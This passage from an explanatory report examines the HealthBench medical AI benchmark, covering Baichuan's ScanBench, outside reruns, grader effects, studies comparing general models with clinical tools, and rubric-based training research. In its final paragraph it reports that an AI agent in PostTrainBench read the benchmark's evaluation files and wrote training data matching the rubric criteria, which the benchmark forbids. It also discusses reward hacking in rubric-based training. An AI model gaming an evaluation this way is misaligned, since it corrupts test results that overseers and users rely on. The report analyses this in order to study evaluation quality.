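M4's hallucination rate was 3.3%, down from 3.5% for M3. According to 杨, the rates on the same measure were 3.8% for GPT-5.5, 6.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 9.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese general-purpose model. Baichuan calls M4 "clinical-grade", meaning ready for use under a physician's supervision. It warns against using M4's output directly for a final diagnosis, a prescription or emergency care.

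### Why Baichuan built ScanBench

HealthBench grades a single reply, so it can credit a good first question but can't measure how a model uses the answer. In a consultation, a doctor uses each answer to decide what to ask next. Baichuan argues that many models have a great deal of knowledge but show "inquiry inertia", meaning that they don't ask for missing facts, or they ask a few questions and reach a conclusion too quickly.

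ScanBench, which Baichuan introduced with M3, follows a patient through 303 cases from 12 hospital departments. It borrows its format from the practical exams in which medical students move between stations. Each case has three:

- In the first, the model questions a simulated patient. GPT-4.1 checks how many important facts the model has uncovered, from a list that averages 29 items per case.
- In the second, the model orders tests from 38 categories. It loses marks for missing essential tests and for ordering unnecessary ones.
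- In the third, it gives a diagnosis, and an answer in the wrong branch of the international classification of diseases costs it marks.

M3 scored 74.9 for questioning, 72.1 for tests and 74.4 for diagnosis. In questioning, it scored 12.4 points higher than GPT-5.2-High and more than 20 points higher than experienced hospital doctors. On the part about danger signs, M3 scored 75.8 and the doctors scored 40.1.

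The comparison with doctors should be treated with caution, because a doctor who recognises a condition after ten good questions may stop there, while further questions still earn points on the checklist. Baichuan excluded routine items that a model could easily game, such as repeating the patient's age. But it had also trained M3 on simulated patients and rewarded it separately for questioning, tests and diagnosis, the three things that ScanBench measures. ScanBench fills a gap in HealthBench, but it is no more independent of Baichuan's training than HealthBench is, and it is less independent in one respect because Baichuan wrote it.

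For M4, Baichuan extended the test to follow-up visits. M4 scored 79.0 on first visits and 74.7 on follow-ups.

### Other Chinese models

In its comparison for M3, Baichuan reported that AntAngelMed, a competitor's medical model, scored 39.6 on HealthBench Hard. That is 4.9 points above M2 and 4.8 below M3.

Moonshot AI reported a HealthBench score of 58.0 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a general-purpose model. That is within 2.1 points of M2's score, so a model can reach that range without specialised medical training.

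ByteDance's MedXIAOHE works with medical images as well as text, while HealthBench has no images. *MedXIAOHE* (2026) reports that the model scored 82.6 on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, compared with 76.2 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. On Medbullets, a set of exam-style text questions, MedXIAOHE scored 94.2 and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 88.3. These results are not comparable with HealthBench scores.

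## Outside runs, leaderboards and research papers

Most of the scores so far come from companies with their own model or product to promote. Benchmarking projects, hospital researchers and academics have also used HealthBench. They usually have less reason to favour one model, but many change the grader or use only some of the conversations. Changing the grader alone may move a score by more than ten points.

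### Rerunning the test with Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals lets anyone run HealthBench, HealthBench Hard or HealthBench Consensus with one command. Users can pick the grader, limit the number of conversations and break the score down by theme or axis. The software estimates the margin of error by bootstrapping, which means drawing 1,000 random samples from the conversation scores and measuring how much their averages vary.

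The default grader is GPT-4o mini, a small and by now old OpenAI model, where OpenAI used GPT-4.1. In February 2026 the project published scores for three older models, each tested on 250 conversations per version. The table gives the Inspect Evals score first and the score from OpenAI's paper second. (For Consensus, the project lists error rates, which the table subtracts from 100.)

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
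|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 39.8 / 42 | 18.0 / 8 | 79.9 / 92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.7 / 35 | 20.5 / 2 | 78.2 / 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6 / 52 | 24.3 / 19 | 80.6 / 92 |

The standard errors are about 2 points, so chance can't explain why Claude scored 18.5 points higher on Hard. Gemini's scores come from a later version because the one OpenAI tested was no longer available.

All three models scored higher on Hard and lower on Consensus than in OpenAI's paper. This could happen if GPT-4o mini marks fewer criteria as met than GPT-4.1. Such a grader would mostly miss good points on Consensus, where models usually do what the criteria ask. On Hard, where penalties are common, it would also miss mistakes. In the warfarin case, missing the false reassurance in reply B would raise that reply's score from −0.17 to 0.33.

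Other runs graded by GPT-4o mini show a similar pattern. On all 5,000 conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 22 (16 in OpenAI's paper) and GPT-4o matched its published 32. On a sample of 250, o3 scored 50.5, below its published 60. GPT-5.1 scored 50.2 on that sample, 14 points below the raw score in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card. This grader seems to score weak models too high and strong ones too low, which makes the differences between models look smaller than in OpenAI's results.

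Inspect Evals also includes a test of the grader itself. It uses 60,896 examples in which physicians have already judged whether a fixed reply meets a criterion. The grader judges the same examples, and the test scores its agreement with the physicians as macro F1. For "met" verdicts, F1 combines the share that are right with the share of truly met criteria that the grader finds. The software calculates F1 separately for "met" and "not met" and averages the two, so a grader can't do well by giving the same verdict every time.

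This test treats the physicians' majority view as the right answer. If three out of four physicians consider a criterion met, a grader that marks it unmet is scored as wrong. A high score therefore means that the grader usually matches the majority view, including on points where physicians disagree.

The project tried three small graders on this test, found no statistically significant difference and kept GPT-4o mini as the default. GPT-4.1 was not one of the three, so the grader could still explain the gaps in the table. GPT-4.1 is the better choice for scores close to OpenAI's, while the default is cheaper and still allows a rough comparison of models run together.

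### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes runs that follow OpenAI's method much more closely. Artificial Analysis benchmarks models from many developers under the same conditions. It gives each model all 5,000 HealthBench conversations once, and GPT-4.1 grades the replies. It runs each of the 525 HealthBench Professional conversations four times, with GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort as the grader. The models get no system prompt and no tools.

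Artificial Analysis uses a length-adjusted score as its main score, but also publishes the raw score and the average answer length. Readers can therefore check whether a model scored higher by writing more, which they can't do with Meta's or Baichuan's reports.

If a conversation still fails after repeated attempts, for example because of an error at the developer's end, it scores zero. Without this rule, the length formula would add 12 points on HealthBench and 6 on HealthBench Professional for an empty reply, because it is 2,000 characters under the mark. The rule can lower the score of a model whose provider blocks certain medical questions, although Artificial Analysis considers the effect on its tests immaterial.

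OpenAI averaged eight answers per conversation in its main comparisons on HealthBench Professional, according to a slide deck by Onyeije (2026). Anthropic averaged five. Whether a tester averages four, five or eight answers makes little difference. If a model's scores on the same conversation have a standard deviation of 15 points across attempts, the random error from this source over 525 conversations is about 0.3 points with four attempts per conversation and 0.2 with eight. Outside testers and developers use the same conversations, so a gap of more than about a point between their scores probably has another cause.

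A developer's score and Artificial Analysis's score for the same model may differ because they used different graders. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI and Artificial Analysis both use GPT-5.4, while Anthropic has used two of its own Claude models, so the two scores should agree more closely for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's. Scores may also differ because the model was run at a different reasoning effort, or because the developer reported the score of a product such as ChatGPT for Clinicians, while Artificial Analysis tests the model alone.

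Artificial Analysis doesn't count either test towards its *Healthcare & Medical Index*, which ranks models for medical work. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the index with a score of 58. Health knowledge and long office tasks with many files make up half of the index. The rest covers reasoning over long records, using software tools, avoiding false claims, and answering difficult academic questions. A model can therefore rank high on the index without being good at the conversations that HealthBench tests, such as those in which a worried patient needs to know when to go to hospital.

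### Sites that collect scores

Some leaderboards run no tests. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* page ranks four models on self-reported scores, with Claude Fable 5 first at 66.0. Its page for the original HealthBench, which also has no verified results, ranks five models, with Kimi K2 Thinking first at 58.0.

Kimi is first only because the list is missing higher scores. Baichuan reported 65.1 for M3, Anthropic reported 67.1 for Claude Opus 5, and even o3 had 59.8 in August 2025. In the Professional ranking, Claude Fable 5's 66.0 lies between Claude Opus 5's raw and length-adjusted scores, so whether it belongs above or below Opus 5 depends on whether the 66.0 is raw or length-adjusted.

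Such sites are useful for finding a developer's original report. Their rankings combine scores from different graders and effort settings, and sometimes mix raw and adjusted scores, so they are a poor basis for choosing a model.

### General models against clinical tools

Researchers at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 against OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions, and a competitor, UpToDate Expert AI. Nature Medicine published the study, *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, in June 2026. About two thirds of American physicians use OpenEvidence, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

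The study had three parts:

- 500 exam questions from MedQA, a test of medical knowledge.
- 500 items from HealthBench, a tenth of the full test.
- 100 de-identified questions that physicians had put to a general-purpose model in a live clinical environment.

A panel of three AI models graded the answers in the first two parts. In the third, 12 American clinicians gave 1,800 ratings without knowing which system had written each answer. That comes to three ratings per answer if they also rated Google's AI Overview, which the researchers included for reference.

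All three general models beat both clinical tools in every part of the study, according to CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*. An earlier version, which tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also found the general models ahead.

EMARKETER points out that OpenAI created HealthBench, and that general models are trained on huge public datasets that include medical exams. OpenEvidence made a related objection, which Kucharski describes in *Benchmark bickering* as contamination, meaning that the models' training data may have included the benchmark questions. OpenEvidence also called for the journal to retract the study.

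OpenAI's authorship of HealthBench can't fully explain the clinical tools' lower scores, because Google's and Anthropic's models beat them too. It could still matter indirectly if HealthBench rewards a style that all three general chatbots share, such as long answers that cover every point. The blinded ratings are better evidence against both objections, since they used neither OpenAI's criteria nor public questions.

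HealthBench is also an odd test for OpenEvidence and UpToDate, which serve clinicians, because many of its conversations come from laypeople. HealthBench Professional would have matched them better, but OpenAI released it only two months before the study appeared. The HealthBench result is good evidence about which system better answers a broad mix of health questions, but much weaker evidence about which one a doctor should consult on the ward.

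The physicians' questions may also have favoured the general models, because doctors had originally written them for a general model. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead used 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had submitted to OpenEvidence, a clinical tool, along with 187 questions from HealthBench. In blinded comparisons on questions from their own specialty, 149 physicians judged OpenEvidence's answers against those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

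iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, an article from another company in the field, describes two 2026 studies with opposite conclusions and warns that the source of the questions tilted each of them. If doctors learn to phrase questions in a way that suits the tool they use, a sample from one tool's users gives that tool an advantage.

Feng and colleagues used HealthBench's questions but not its scoring. Instead, physicians compared whole answers along five dimensions. This costs far more than automatic grading, but it avoids the doubts about automatic graders and removes much of the advantage that longer answers gain by meeting more criteria on a list, though physicians may prefer longer answers too.

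### Training models with rubrics

Within weeks of HealthBench's release, researchers were also training models on its conversations. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI tested whether rubrics make a better training signal than an overall mark. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

Their main medical experiment trained on about 20,000 prompts from other medical datasets and no HealthBench conversations. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o mini gave the rewards, based on 16 replies to each prompt. The team then tested the trained model on all 5,000 HealthBench conversations.

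The best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on marks from 1 to 10 given without a rubric. In that version, the grader read the rubric and then gave a single overall mark, which worked better than adding up points, as HealthBench does.

A second set of experiments did train on HealthBench. The team set aside 1,000 conversations for testing and trained on 3,500 of the others:

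| Training signal | Score on the 1,000 held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| HealthBench's human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

The best result here is 50% higher than with an overall mark given without a rubric, compared with 31% higher in the main experiment. Gunjal and colleagues also attribute larger gains to testing on the same kind of data. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than those a model wrote from a reference answer, even though the test used physicians' criteria. A developer could therefore train for HealthBench quite effectively without using its rubrics.

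Some of the differences are too small to rely on. The paper describes even the weakest rubric method as significantly better than grading with a reference answer, but the two scores are only 0.3 points apart. In another experiment, removing the criteria that penalize mistakes left the score unchanged at 37.2. The team suspects that models are bad at predicting which mistakes to penalize. The result is more worrying for medical training than the averages suggest, because those criteria are meant to catch dangerous advice.

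GPT-4o mini assigned the rewards in training and also graded the main experiment's results. A model can learn to produce answers that a particular grader overrates, and the same grader will then overrate them in the test. These scores are useful for comparing training methods, but not for comparison with OpenAI's published results.

To test how well graders recognise good answers, the team paired practitioner-approved answers to about 3,000 HealthBench prompts with deliberately altered versions. Graders of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had the rubric, and small graders improved the most. This supports HealthBench's basic design, although spotting a deliberate alteration is probably easier than ranking two unaltered answers.

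A later paper, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), randomly split HealthBench's conversations into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. It trained four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, using a larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to give the rewards. The results are averages over five runs.

Holding out 1,000 conversations stops a model from memorising the test, but a random split leaves the training and test sets very similar. The 34 behaviours in HealthBench Consensus appear in 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations, so about 730 of the 1,000 test conversations would include at least one of them, and training would already have covered nearly all of these behaviours.

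The split matters even more for later tests of the same model. Its training data would include 80% of the conversations in the full HealthBench and roughly 800 of the 1,000 in HealthBench Hard. Only the held-out conversations would give a meaningful score, and these differ between papers. HealthBench Professional would be a fairer test because it uses a separate set of conversations.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used HealthBench as an outside check. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts with their own rubrics, then tested it at several stages on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The patterns they had found with their own rubrics also appeared on HealthBench, but were weaker.

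They attribute the weaker effect to HealthBench's mix of criteria. About 22.5% of its criteria reward the absence of something bad, compared with 8.6% in their own rubrics, where 90.2% reward the presence of something good. A model that learns to keep adding content has less to gain when a larger share of the criteria can count against it.

The paper reports two scores for each stage, one using OpenAI's formula and one that gives credit for every mistake a reply avoids, as Baichuan's reward does. The second score was higher at every stage, so anyone quoting a HealthBench score from a training paper should check which formula produced it.

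### HealthBench as a task for AI agents

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can train a language model themselves. Each agent gets a small base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and has ten hours on one graphics processor to improve it for one test. One of the seven tests is HealthBench-Easy, a selection of 245 HealthBench conversations.

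For HealthBench-Easy, the researchers chose conversations with at least five turns, criteria for completeness and no more than two negative criteria. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether replies cover the expected points, with few penalties for mistakes. GPT-5 mini grades the replies, and the scores are not comparable with those on the full HealthBench.

Averaged over four base models, the scores were:

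| Version | HealthBench-Easy |
|---|---|
| Base models | 9.5 |
| Base models with examples in the prompt | 19.1 |
| After training by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.8 |
| Developers' own instruction-following versions | 43.3 |

The best agent closed just over a quarter of the gap between the base models and the developers' own versions. Putting a few examples in the prompt closed about as much of it without any training. Much of the early gain on tests like this comes from teaching a base model to answer in the expected form, which requires little medical knowledge.

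Newer agents have done much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, covers three of the four base models. One of them, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.0 on the HealthBench task before training, and Alibaba's instruction-following version scored 29.6. The model scored 27.5 when trained by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 32.6 by Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, and 34.9 by Claude Code with Kimi K3. Alibaba built its version for general use, while the agents were training for known tests, so the two higher scores don't mean the agents made a better health assistant.

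*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) sets a broader task, in which a single model has to do well on HealthBench-Easy and five other tests. The agents can run the evaluation script themselves, so they can see which changes raise the score and keep those.

PostTrainBench forbids training on test data, and an AI judge looks for violations. One agent, Kimi K2.5, read the HealthBench evaluation files, extracted the themes and rubric criteria, and wrote training data to match them. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination, even though the agent didn't copy the conversations directly and a search for copied test questions would not find it.
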